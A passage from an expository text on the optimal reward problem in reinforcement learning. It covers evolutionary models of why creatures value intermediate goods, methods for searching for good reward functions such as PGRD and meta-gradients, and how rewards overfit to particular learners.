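Slow learning can also look like a stored reward. Suppose an agent averages over all its experience, so its learning rate after n drinks is 1/n. If it has drunk 1,000 times before the food disappears, and drinking then leads to nothing, it takes another 1,000 drinks to halve the learned value of drinking. An agent that has stopped learning will keep drinking even if it was only ever rewarded for meals.

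An onlooker can also mistake a built-in reward for a learned value, because some built-in rewards fade with use. The bonus of 1/(n + 1) for seldom-tried actions shrinks with every attempt, whether or not food follows. To check for this, the onlooker can compare the agent whose food was removed with a second agent whose food stays in place. If both agents' use of the action declines at the same rate, the missing food is not the cause.

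The onlooker also needs to know what else the agent could be doing. An agent with a reward of 0.05 for each drink will stop drinking if it discovers something nearby that gives 0.06 at every step, even though its reward still includes drinking. And if the water leads to something else the agent is rewarded for, such as a shelter on the next square, the agent may keep going to the water for that reason after the food has gone.

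## Natural selection as a designer of rewards

Singh and colleagues drew a comparison with animals in which natural selection is the designer. In that case, an objective-only reward would be pleasure only in having descendants. People often do want children, but they also want food, sex and safety, usually without thinking about what these lead to. Economists have offered two explanations. One is that an animal would learn too slowly from births alone, and the other is that no animal is born knowing enough about what leads to births.

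### Too few births to learn from

The first explanation comes from the economist Arthur Robson. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, summarize it as a problem of small samples. Robson's agents must learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. An agent that cares only about descendants has very few results to judge the foods by. If it also enjoys certain nutrients, it gets a result from every meal, which helps most in conditions its ancestors never met.

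Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 percent of the time. At that rate, more than a third of creatures would see no birth from their first 50 encounters. Suppose a healthier partner raises the chance to 3 percent. A creature would need about 2,000 encounters with each kind of partner to detect the difference from births alone, at two standard errors. A creature that finds healthy partners attractive can favor them without that evidence. The penalty for thirst helped the thirsty animal in much the same way.

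*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulation that shows what can happen when the reward leaves out a necessary step. The agents decided when to reproduce. With a reward based on energy, they learned to lose interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. A separate positive reward for each mating prevented this loss of interest. But energy, like mating, is only a means to having descendants, so the experiment compares two intermediate rewards and doesn't test a reward for descendants.

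### A creature with imperfect beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels start from a creature that already has beliefs about the consequences of its actions. It meets one option, such as a chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the creature accepts and q if it rejects, and both vary from one situation to the next. The creature sees a signal of each probability, s_p and s_q. It might notice that game is plentiful, or that a jealous rival is guarding the food. A rule φ turns each signal into an estimated probability.

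Success has a utility of 1 for the creature and failure a utility of 0. The act of eating has a utility of y, whatever follows. The creature therefore eats when

y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

Utility here is the agent reward, and the chance of success is the designer's objective. Mutation produces creatures with different values of y, and those that succeed most often come to dominate the population.

The critical restriction is that the creature applies the same φ to every signal. Ideally it would trust some signals more than others, but then it would have to be born knowing how reliable each kind is. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that genes can hardly pass on this knowledge. Mutations easily make some animals like carrots a little more and others a little less, and selection favors the taste that works best, even if carrots affect reproduction in complicated ways. Evolving a brain with built-in knowledge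 of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a vastly larger search. Animals can't learn everything from experience either, because a famine may come next year even after generations of plenty.

Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of eating and δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q) the creature's estimate of it. The best y satisfies

𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The creature is undecided when δ = −y, and the equation requires that eating and refusing then be equally good on average. If eating were better, a slightly larger y would raise the chance of success by turning some refusals into meals, and if eating were worse, a slightly smaller y would help. The proof assumes that the true advantage of eating, on average, never falls as the creature's estimate of it rises.

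The converse follows from the same equation. A creature that reads its signals correctly is undecided only when the two choices are equally good on average, so its best y is zero. A creature with a full causal and statistical understanding of its world would therefore do best wanting only descendants. It would still make mistakes because its signals are noisy, but no change of reward could prevent them. This is the earlier result about unlimited agents, applied to biology. A creature with faulty beliefs can also do best with y = 0, but only if its errors happen to balance out in the cases where it is undecided.

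### A taste for eating, in numbers

In one of the paper's examples, refusing food always gives a one-in-three chance of success, so q = 1/3. The chance of success after eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the creature perceives it perfectly. Its estimate of q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the creature treats it as accurate. It therefore overestimates q on average, at 1/2 instead of 1/3, and refuses too many meals.

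Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best utility for eating is 1/3. The chances of success below follow from their assumptions.

| | No utility for eating | Utility of 1/3 for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Creature that trusts the noise | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Creature that knows q is 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

Suppose eating gives a chance of 0.5 and the creature's noisy estimate for refusing is 0.7. Without the extra utility from taste, the creature refuses a meal it should eat. With it, eating scores 0.83 and the creature eats. The taste also causes some errors, such as eating when the true chance is 0.2 and the noisy estimate is 0.4. On balance, it recovers a little under half of what the creature loses to bad information. The same taste harms a creature that knows q, because that creature now eats every time, however dangerous the food.

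If the creature faced only this situation, selection could correct its beliefs instead, with a suitable φ. But Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that it faces many such situations with different values of q, and they show that any one φ makes y = 0 best for only one of those values. If the creature takes its signals at face value, the best utility is 1 − 2q, which is a taste for the option when q is below one half and an aversion when q is above it. At q = 0.8, for example, it is −0.6.

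The argument depends on allowing a separate utility for each situation but not a separate rule for forming beliefs. Someone could object that an animal might just as easily inherit an exaggerated belief in the benefits of eating as a desire to eat. Adding 1/3 to φ(s_p) would produce exactly the same choices as setting y to 1/3, so watching the animal eat couldn't distinguish the two. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic. They need only the weaker claim that an animal's ways of forming beliefs are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. That seems likely, but it doesn't settle whether any particular inherited bias is a desire or a belief.

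### Which goods need a utility of their own

The best utility for an action depends on the creature's mistakes about it, not on how valuable the action is. For example, a creature that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate utility for courtship, however much courtship contributes to reproduction. Only mistakes in close decisions matter, since a small change in utility can't alter an easy choice.

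An action should carry more utility when the creature has poor information about its value. Suppose that when the creature estimates an action's advantage at t, the true average advantage is a + bt, with a and b positive. The best utility to attach to the action is then a/b. If a = 0.1, this is 0.2 when b = 0.5 but 1 when b = 0.1, where the creature's estimate is much less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds. Nobody is likely to have reliable information that it would be better not to blink.

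They explain the fear of snakes by how much a creature can safely learn from experience. Suppose a swamp full of poisonous snakes kills a visitor once in 1,000 crossings and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills twice in 1,000 meals and makes the eater very ill the rest of the time. The mushroom is deadlier per meal, but an eater who survives the first meal learns to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe keeps crossing it, and has a 63 percent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms, because a visitor to the swamp gets no warning before a fatal bite.

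The model also accounts for temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a hunt but poor information about whether to eat a steak within reach. The same food should then have a higher utility when it is within reach. In one example, the best extra utility is 1/8 for food the creature would have to seek out and 3/8 for food in front of it. Selection could produce both with a utility of 1/8 for eating and a loss of 1/4 for leaving visible food uneaten. A creature with these utilities would be happier if it had never seen the food, just as a dinner guest may want the host to put the cashews away.

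Samuelson and Swinkels chose these cases because they fit everyday experience. The model isn't based on measurements of ancestral dangers or of how well anyone judged them, and other numbers produce the opposite pattern, in which the creature needs a push only where its information is better. The model gives a good reason to expect some intermediate goods to have a utility of their own, but it is much less helpful for predicting which ones.

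### Inherited goals in a simulated world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that evolved their own goals. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the simulation in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The creatures moved about a grid with food, predators and hiding places. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. Offspring inherited their parents' genes with some mutations.

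Each creature had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the creature sensed and output a number rating how good its situation was. The creature inherited this network, which never changed during its life. The action network chose the creature's next move. The creature inherited the action network's starting weights, but they changed as it learned.

After every move, the creature compared its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation had risen, the creature became more likely to repeat the move in similar circumstances, and if it had fallen, less likely. The creature received no other reward, even for eating. One whose network gave high evaluations when predators were near would have learned to approach them, and would probably have left few offspring.

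This learning signal has the form of an undiscounted potential-based shaping reward, but its effect didn't cancel out because the creatures judged each move by its immediate result rather than a lifetime total. A high inherited score for being near food could therefore draw them towards it, as leaf scores guided the short-sighted planners in the corridor.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations of creatures lasted before dying out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner. The comparison also included creatures with fixed random weights and creatures that moved at random.

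The original paper reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run. They also tried creatures that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of networks.

| Population | Mean survival with networks, in steps | Mean survival with rules, in steps |
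|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |
| Random movement | 864 | not applicable |

The first three rows are in the same order as in the original. Adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by about 6 percent with networks and 11 percent with rules. The 2,000-step limit probably hides some of the benefit, because with networks, 479 of the populations that evolved and learned were still alive at the end, compared with 347 of those that only learned. Selection may also have too little time to work in such a short run, which could be why the networks that only evolved did worse than random movement.

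Even the 6 and 11 percent can't be credited to inherited goals alone, because the same populations also inherited their initial action networks. A cleaner test would let the evaluation networks evolve but give every newborn a random action network.

### Goals that selection stops maintaining

Ackley and Littman also looked at how the genes changed during a run. In early generations, the genes that made being near food feel good were much the same across the population, while the genes for the creatures' first actions varied. Later the pattern reversed. They argued that early creatures had to learn to approach food, so any that didn't value being near it were at a disadvantage. Once creatures approached food from birth, this preference mattered less and mutations could alter it.

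Ackley and Littman took this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first have to learn becomes inborn. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect in this world or measured its strength. Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects bad learning from selection. A creature with a harmful goal can then still thrive, as long as its inborn behaviour is good.

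In this simulation, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a good can be vital to a creature even if the creature doesn't value it for its own sake. The creature may already understand what the good leads to, or pursue it by instinct. Instinct may also explain some behavior that seems to reveal a motive. For example, an animal that freezes when it sees a predator may do so automatically, without any desire for safety.

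### Getting used to good things

People soon get used to a better standard of living, and they judge what they have by comparison. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used the optimal reward framework to ask whether a learner might benefit from a reward that works the same way. They gave simulated agents the task's reward plus terms that compared each outcome with the agent's expectations and with an aspiration level. These agents learned faster than agents given only the task's reward and outperformed them in a wide range of environments, but they were less happy, judged by the reward they experienced.

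The comparison helped by making the agents explore. An outcome below the aspiration level disappoints the agent, so it tries something else, much as a small penalty for hunger drove the thirsty animal to try new actions. Expectations were most useful where rewards were rare or the environment changed. The agents did badly if the comparisons went unchecked or if there were too many similar options. The simulations show that dissatisfaction can be useful to a learner, but they don't show that human dissatisfaction evolved for this purpose.

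Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) offers an evolutionary explanation from economics. In its model, selection favors creatures whose utility adjusts to past experience. A creature that foresaw those adjustments could make worse choices between present and future, because it would know that success today will raise the standard for tomorrow. This problem is smaller if the creature chooses by one utility and experiences another.

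### Where the comparison with a designer fails

Selection doesn't compare every possible reward. In his popular book *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly reports that Ackley found resources his evolved creatures had never used. Ackley edited their genes to exploit these resources, and the edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them. But their populations were always smaller than those of the naturally evolved creatures, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no survival figures, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that selection had missed a change that helped individuals and harmed the population.

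Treating natural selection as the designer also raises the question of what its objective would be. In the formal definition, the objective and the environment distribution stay fixed while the designer varies the reward. Mitchell and Forrest point out that Ackley and Littman's world had no fitness measure set in advance, and that a creature's fitness emerged from its interactions. If most creatures come to like the same food, that food runs short and the liking becomes less useful. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid this complication by assuming that a creature's success doesn't depend on how common its type is. Their other assumptions ensure that small mutations can lead all the way to the best utility. Without those assumptions, selection could stop at an inferior one.

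Environments have also changed faster than inherited tastes. A common explanation for overeating is that people evolved where food was scarce and now live where it is abundant. Samuelson and Swinkels accept this explanation, and give the example of an urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter, which people now have reason to resist. But they don't think all inner conflict comes from such a mismatch, since in their model temptation was useful in the ancestral environment too.

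Their numerical example shows how much a change in conditions could hurt the creature's chances of success. Suppose going hungry becomes safer, so that q rises from 1/3 to 2/3, while the creature still trusts the same noise. With its inherited utility of 1/3 for eating, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. It would succeed 67 percent of the time with no utility for eating, and 69 percent with the best utility for the new conditions, which is an aversion of 1/3.

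## How good reward functions are found and what the search costs

In nature, rewards can evolve over thousands of generations, but a designer needs computing time to test each one. Before the designer can score a candidate reward in the outer search, an agent has to use it in an inner search for good behavior. Methods of searching for rewards differ mainly in how much information they extract from each agent's lifetime.

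### Trying every reward

Exhaustive search uses only the score of each life, and the scores don't affect which reward is tried next. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on the thirsty animal, which lived for 75,000 steps. Running one life per reward takes 243 million steps, and running one in each of the twelve layouts takes 2.9 billion. They also repeated the search for several learning rates and rates of random action. In the boxes experiment, testing each of the 54,000 rewards for one life of 10,000 steps takes 540 million steps.

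The later search by Booth and colleagues was larger. They ran ten agents for 400,000 steps on each of 5,196 rewards, or about 20.8 billion steps for every setting of the discount factor and learning rate. This is feasible with Q-learning because each step changes only one number in a table. Their neural networks took 3 to 11 minutes per agent, so the same search with one of those methods would have taken 108 to 397 days, training one agent at a time. They tested 107 rewards on the networks instead.

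The number of candidate rewards also grows very quickly as the reward distinguishes more cases. With nine possible values for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 candidates. Seven situations, as in the table of rewards for the boxes, would give about 4.8 million. If the designer wanted a separate value for each of the thirsty animal's six actions in each of its 144 states, the number of candidates would have more than 800 digits.

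### Breeding reward programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed list of candidate reward functions with genetic programming. This method starts with a population of random programs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by altering and recombining the most successful. Each program takes the thirsty animal's situation as input and returns a reward. Its score is the number of steps the animal spends without hunger, measured over a range of layouts.

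When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best of them beat the reward that Singh and colleagues had found. Niekum attributes this to the evolutionary search, which could use values between those on the original list. He then let the programs also use the animal's column and row. Progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better.

That is a little surprising, because the food and water move between lives. They are always in corners, though, so a program could have made corners in general attractive. Niekum doesn't report how the evolved programs used the position.

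He also added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, and they slowed the search only a little. This partly answers the worry that researchers had found useful rewards only by choosing the relevant features in advance. But four is still very few, and the paper shows its results in graphs without exact scores.

Genetic programming needs at least one full agent lifetime to evaluate each program. It also doesn't use information about how the reward produced the behavior, which the designer often knows from building the agent.

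### From reward to behavior through a planner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis used that knowledge in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), improves the reward during a single agent's lifetime. It works for planners, which turn their current reward into behavior by a fixed calculation, so the designer can compute how changing the reward changes the policy.

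The reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = η · φ(s, a). One feature might be whether the agent has just eaten, and another how long ago it was last in this place. The method adjusts the weights η. With T as the planner's model of the world, the planner scores each action by

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, b)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions b available there. At depth 0 the score is just r(s, a), so depth 0 in this method corresponds to depth 1 in the corridor. The planner then chooses action a with probability

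μ(a) = e^{τQ_d(s, a)} / Σ e^{τQ_d(s, b)}

so that actions with higher scores are more likely, and a large τ makes the best one almost certain.

The designer needs to know how each score changes with the weights. This gradient has nearly the same form as the score:

∇Q_d(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

where b* is the best action in s′. In other words, the gradient is the discounted amount of each feature that the planner expects to collect, and the planner can add it up while it plans. The effect on the choice of action follows from it:

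∇μ(a) / μ(a) = τ [∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ μ(b) ∇Q_d(s, b)]

This compares the features that follow the chosen action with the average over all actions. After each step, the method updates a fading record z of these comparisons and then the weights, using the designer's reward f for that step:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

η ← η + α (f z − λη)

For example, suppose a bird goes left or right with equal probability. Its plan for going right collects 0.9 of the recency feature and its plan for going left collects 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If τ is 1 and the bird goes right, the comparison is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A worm on that step would raise the weight on recency by 0.4α. If the worm came three steps later and β were 0.9, the choice would contribute 0.9³ × 0.4α, or about 0.29α. If the bird had gone left and then eaten, the contribution would have been negative. Over many meals, the weight rises if seeking out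 neglected places tends to lead to food.

At depth 0 the planner ignores its model, and PGRD reduces to an older method by Bartlett and Baxter that adjusts a policy directly.

### When the weights settle

Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a stable point, which is typically a local optimum of the designer's objective. The proof has several conditions:

- For any fixed weights, the agent and its world together have a single long-run distribution of states, so the long-run score doesn't depend on the starting point.
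- The model stays fixed, and the features are bounded.
- The weights never reach a value at which the policy has no gradient, as can happen when two plans tie.
- The constant λ, which pulls the weights towards zero, is positive.
- The step sizes α add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this.

Even then, the weights follow an approximate gradient, which is close to the true one only when β is near 1. The experiments also don't meet the proof's conditions, because α stayed fixed, λ was 0, and in two of the four experiments the agent was still learning its model.

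Three experiments used the bird in its three corridors. In the first, the bird could see the worm. A planner of depth 6 could already reach any worm and gained nothing from a new reward, while shallower planners improved. If the reward had a separate weight for every action in every situation, planners of all depths approached the best possible score. A reward with only a few features, most of them based on recency, brought planners of depths 3 to 5 close to that score sooner, but planners of depths 0 to 2 never got there.

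In the second experiment, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. With the detailed reward, every planner still eventually reached the best score, but learning took more than ten times as long. The depth-0 planner learned fastest because it didn't use the faulty model. In the third experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. Looking ahead made the bird do worse than at depth 0 with a fixed objective-only reward, but helped with PGRD.

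The fourth experiment used Acrobot, the two-link arm, with a perfect model. PGRD at depth 6 beat both the depth-6 planner with a fixed reward and PGRD at depth 0.

PGRD adjusts the reward within one life but still leaves some outer search. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues tried many values of α and β and reported the best combination.

### From reward to behavior through a learner

Finding a good reward is harder for a learning agent than for a planner because a learning agent's behavior depends on every reward it has received so far. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) used an agent similar to a Q-learner, with a table of values in which each entry depends on earlier entries and on the reward. After a life ended, they applied the chain rule backwards through its steps to calculate how each reward value affected the designer's score. They then adjusted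 the reward for the next agent.

For the thirsty animal, the method needed just over 100 lives, ran in minutes, and found a reward function that did almost as well as the one from exhaustive search. For the boxes, it needed only 30 lives. In the final comparison, its reward function scored a total of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the best one from exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handmade one.

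The new reward for the boxes was better on average but less consistent. With it, the agent learned very quickly in some layouts but could not learn in others. Dabney and Barto explain that they had selected for the highest total, and early gains in the favorable layouts outweighed the losses elsewhere.

Gradient search can also get stuck. If an agent never eats, small changes in its reward appear to make no difference, so the search has no direction to follow. This happened often enough with the thirsty animal that Dabney and Barto added random changes to the reward after lifetimes in which it never ate. They also found many local optima, where every small change lowers the score but a large one could raise it.

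One way to avoid the search is to use the optimal value function itself as the reward. In an experiment on a grid with three rooms and a fixed goal, this did no better than a random negative reward. The agent apparently cycled through states with positive rewards instead of going to the goal. The same function worked well as a potential.

### Learning a reward and a policy together

Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the approach to neural networks in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and a learned reward with parameters η, and it adjusts both throughout its life. The first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step, which makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it:

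θ′ = θ + α G(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and G is the discounted sum of r_F + w r_η from that step on. r_F is the objective-only reward, such as points in a game, and r_η is the learned reward, with weight w.

The second update changes the learned reward to improve J, the expected total of r_F alone:

η′ = η + α′ ∇_η J, where ∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J × ∇_η θ′

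The chain rule joins the two updates. The factor ∇_θ′ J measures how the designer's score changes with the new policy, and ∇_η θ′ measures how the new policy changes with the learned reward. For the action at step t, the latter is

∇_η θ′ = αw Σ γ^{i−t} ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

with the sum running over all steps i from t onwards. To estimate ∇_θ′ J properly, the agent would need a new episode with its new policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and correct for the difference between the two policies.

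Suppose η is the learned reward for drinking, and raising it by 1 would raise the policy's single parameter by 0.05 in the next update. If raising that parameter by 1 would add 2 meals, the gradient for η is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. With a step size α′ of 0.1, the reward for drinking rises by 0.01. If drinking reduced the number of meals, the gradient would be negative and the reward would fall.

This calculation follows the effect of the reward through only one policy update, whereas Dabney and Barto followed it through a whole life. It would have trouble with the boxes that stayed empty for half the agent's life, because J provides no evidence that opening a box is useful until the agent has eaten. An exhaustive search could find a reward for opening boxes because it scored complete lives, including the half in which food appeared.

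Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games, using A2C, a standard policy-gradient method at the time, with 50 million steps per run. The agent with a learned reward beat ordinary A2C on all 15 games, by more than 10 percent on nine of them. On 13 games, it also beat A2C with a small constant bonus for staying alive.

The comparison is biased toward the new method, though. Zheng and colleagues chose from up to 24 settings for the learned reward and plotted the best results, while ordinary A2C kept its default settings. If they gave each setting five runs, the new method used up to 6 billion steps per game and ordinary A2C used 250 million. Picking the best of many noisy results would have raised the score even if the learned reward had no effect.

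The other tests used five simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a different learning method, PPO. To make the task harder, the agent received its accumulated objective reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four bodies and hurt it on the fifth, Ant. These results are more convincing than the Atari ones because Zheng and colleagues did not tune the method separately for each body. They also trained policies on the learned reward alone, which worked about as well as using both rewards on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah.

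*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists the need for careful tuning as a drawback of the method. It also says the method consistently outperforms the ordinary agents, a claim that overlooks Ant.

### Charging the search to the same budget

None of these comparisons shows whether a designer's extra computing time should go to finding a better reward or to deeper planning with the original one. Bratman and colleagues distinguished weak mitigation, which ignores the computing time spent finding a better reward, from strong mitigation, which counts it.

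Strong mitigation compares two designs under one limit on computing. An ordinary agent spends everything on pursuing the objective-only reward, while a nested agent spends part of its time searching for a better reward. For a budget B, let O(B) be the best score of any ordinary agent that stays within the budget, and N(B) the best score of any nested agent that does. Strong mitigation holds at that budget if

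N(B) > O(B)

The nested agent has an actor, which plans or learns as usual, and a critic, which chooses the actor's reward. The critic observes the designer's objective and treats each choice of reward as an action. Both the actor and the critic have to balance trying new things against using what already works, so the critic can use ordinary learning methods too.

One critic, AtEase, treats the rewards as arms of a multi-armed bandit. A reward can take a while to show its effect, so the critic keeps each one in place for a period before judging it. If the actor's average score under every reward settles in a finite time, the nested agent will, with high probability, come close to the score it would have had with the best reward from the start. The number of steps needed is polynomial in that settling time and the size of the problem. Bratman and colleagues also used PGRD and Q-learning as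 critics.

The budget is the computing time per decision, in milliseconds. The table gives results for actors that had a model from the start. UCT is the planning method based on simulated plans, and TDPlanning is a similar method that learns a value function from those plans.

| Task | Actor | Successful critic | Nested agent better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | Planner of depth 3 to 11 | AtEase, PGRD | about 0.22 ms |
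| Larger foraging grid with pits | UCT | AtEase, PGRD | about 8 ms |
| Foraging with dark rooms and a wrong model | UCT | PGRD | about 2 ms |
| Taxi | TDPlanning | Q-learning | about 4 ms |

On the small grid, every corridor ended in food worth 0.01 that never ran out, and one corridor also held food worth 1. A shallow planner could easily settle for the poorer food. The critics could reward it for visiting neglected places, trying rare actions or being at some distance from the better food. With less than 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner with a critic beat a deeper planner without one. With more time, planners did better without a critic, and at depth 11 a planner without one acted optimally. At 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a whole life of 20,000 decisions took about 4.4 seconds of computing.

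When the actors on the larger grid and in the dark rooms had to learn their models, the nested agents were ahead at every budget tested. This was partly because the critic's rewards made the actor explore, so it learned a better model.

In the taxi task, the agent has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. The Q-learning critic could choose among 36 rewards, such as a reward for reaching a particular square or for the passenger being in a particular place. It chose a new one for each situation, in effect setting the actor one subgoal after another. AtEase had to choose one reward for all situations, and none of them was much use on its own. But the Q-learning critic did poorly when the actor was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suspect the cause was the actor's changing behavior.

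Othello is the largest test. PGRD adjusted 64 weights, one per square, while the actor planned with UCT. With the same planning settings, the nested agent was slower than the ordinary agent, taking nearly twice as long per move at depth 25 with 500 simulated plans. But it needed fewer and shorter plans to play well. Given the same time per move, it scored higher than the ordinary agent on both a six-by-six board and the standard one. The times ranged from roughly 0.01 seconds per move on the small board to 0.15 on the standard one. Some of the gain may come from better leaf evaluation.

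These budgets cover only computing time per decision, not the researchers' work in choosing the features. The Othello agents also had 30,000 games against one fixed opponent to improve their rewards, so the result is weak evidence that the method would produce a good player within ten games.

### When reuse repays an expensive search

A search that fails the test of strong mitigation can still be worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues note that a designer who uses the same reward for long enough can spread the computing needed to find it over that use. If the search takes S steps of computing and the reward saves g steps in every later life, then after S/g lives the reward has saved as many steps as the search took.

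For the thirsty animal, exhaustive search takes at least 3,240 lives of 75,000 steps. If the reward it finds saves each later animal 7,500 steps of learning, it takes 32,400 animals to save as many steps as the search used. The gradient method of Dabney and Barto needed about 100 lives, and the backward calculation roughly doubled the computation in each one. With the same saving per animal, about 2,000 animals would save the equivalent of that search. A species that lasts for many generations can make up for a very long search, but a designer building one robot usually can't.

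The saving also has to last. On the small foraging grid, a designer would no longer need the reward if their computers became fast enough to plan to depth 11. If the designer changes the learning method instead, the old reward may harm the agent's performance.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Someone who keeps adjusting a reward until one learner does well may end up with a reward that works only for that learner. Booth and colleagues raise this objection to the common practice of designing rewards by trial and error. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had used trial and error for their latest reward.

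A reward function can be overfit, just as a model can fit its training data but fail on new data. A reward is overfit to a set of learning setups if some other reward scores lower with those setups but higher across a wider range of them. A setup includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

Booth and colleagues found almost no relation between the rankings of the thirsty animal's rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Rank correlations were also low for other pairs of discount factors (0.04 and 0.12) and between two learning rates (0.11). Among four learning algorithms, the highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, and four of the six pairs had slightly negative correlations.

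These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. With only ten runs per reward, chance can reorder rewards of similar quality, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A better test compared the best reward for one Q-learning setting with each of the top three from another, using 1,000 runs each. The setting's own best reward performed clearly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Some differences were also very large. One reward gave −0.1 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. Over a million steps with this reward, agents using the DDQN algorithm averaged about 232,000 meals, while A2C agents averaged 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this comparison for its large gap, so the gap was likely to shrink when they repeated the test. With 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still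 a ninefold difference.

They also looked for overfitting in the rewards that their 30 participants wrote. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfit by the study's measure. A DDQN agent ate about 138,000 meals when trained on one participant's early reward, and about 1,000 when trained on the reward that participant finally submitted.

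However, this measure can overcount overfitting. It counts a participant as overfitting if any reward they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000 meals with any of three algorithms at standard settings. Participants had chosen their own algorithms and settings, so a final reward could be the best one for the participant's own agent and still count as overfit. All of this evidence also comes from one small world.

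One reply to the concern about overfitting is that an optimal reward is optimal only for a given agent, so a designer who will run only one agent loses nothing by fitting the reward to it. Overfitting matters when the designer replaces the agent, or when researchers use a reward tuned for one algorithm to judge another. For example, removing a component from an algorithm may lower its score only because researchers tuned the reward with that component in place.

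Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that serves as a setting to help the learner. Researchers would compare algorithms on the first and tune the second for each algorithm. Singh and colleagues proposed the same separation between the designer's objective and the agent's reward. Using two rewards removes the unfair comparison but requires a separate search for every new algorithm.

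They also suggest searching for the reward and the agent's other settings together. Automated systems often find a reward first and then hold it fixed while they tune the rest of the agent, so the reward may no longer suit the tuned agent.

A designer who expects to change the agent can also score each reward on several versions of the agent. In the corridor, testing at every depth from 2 to 6 would rule out the larger bonuses, but it would require five times as many trials as testing at depth 2 alone.

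## What learned rewards contain in larger systems

The thirsty animal's reward consisted of four numbers, and Singh and colleagues chose in advance which features it could depend on. Later researchers have searched for rewards in the form of neural networks and whole computer programs, for agents that play team games or control robot hands. These searches are a harder test of whether a good reward still favors intermediate steps, because the learners are more capable and the researchers sometimes used the search to find which steps to reward.

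### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) studied the optimal reward problem in nearly its original form. They searched for a single reward that would work for a long series of agents. Each agent starts with a random policy, faces a task drawn from a distribution, and learns from that reward alone. They scored a reward by the agent's total return on the designer's objective over its lifetime, which can include thousands of episodes.

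The learned reward is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its past inputs. It receives the agent's whole history over its lifetime so far, including the designer's rewards, while the policy receives only the current state. An extended form of the meta-gradient method adjusts the network.

| Task | True in every life | Differs between lives or changes within one | Behaviour that the learned reward favors |
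|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One goal exists | The place of the invisible goal | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
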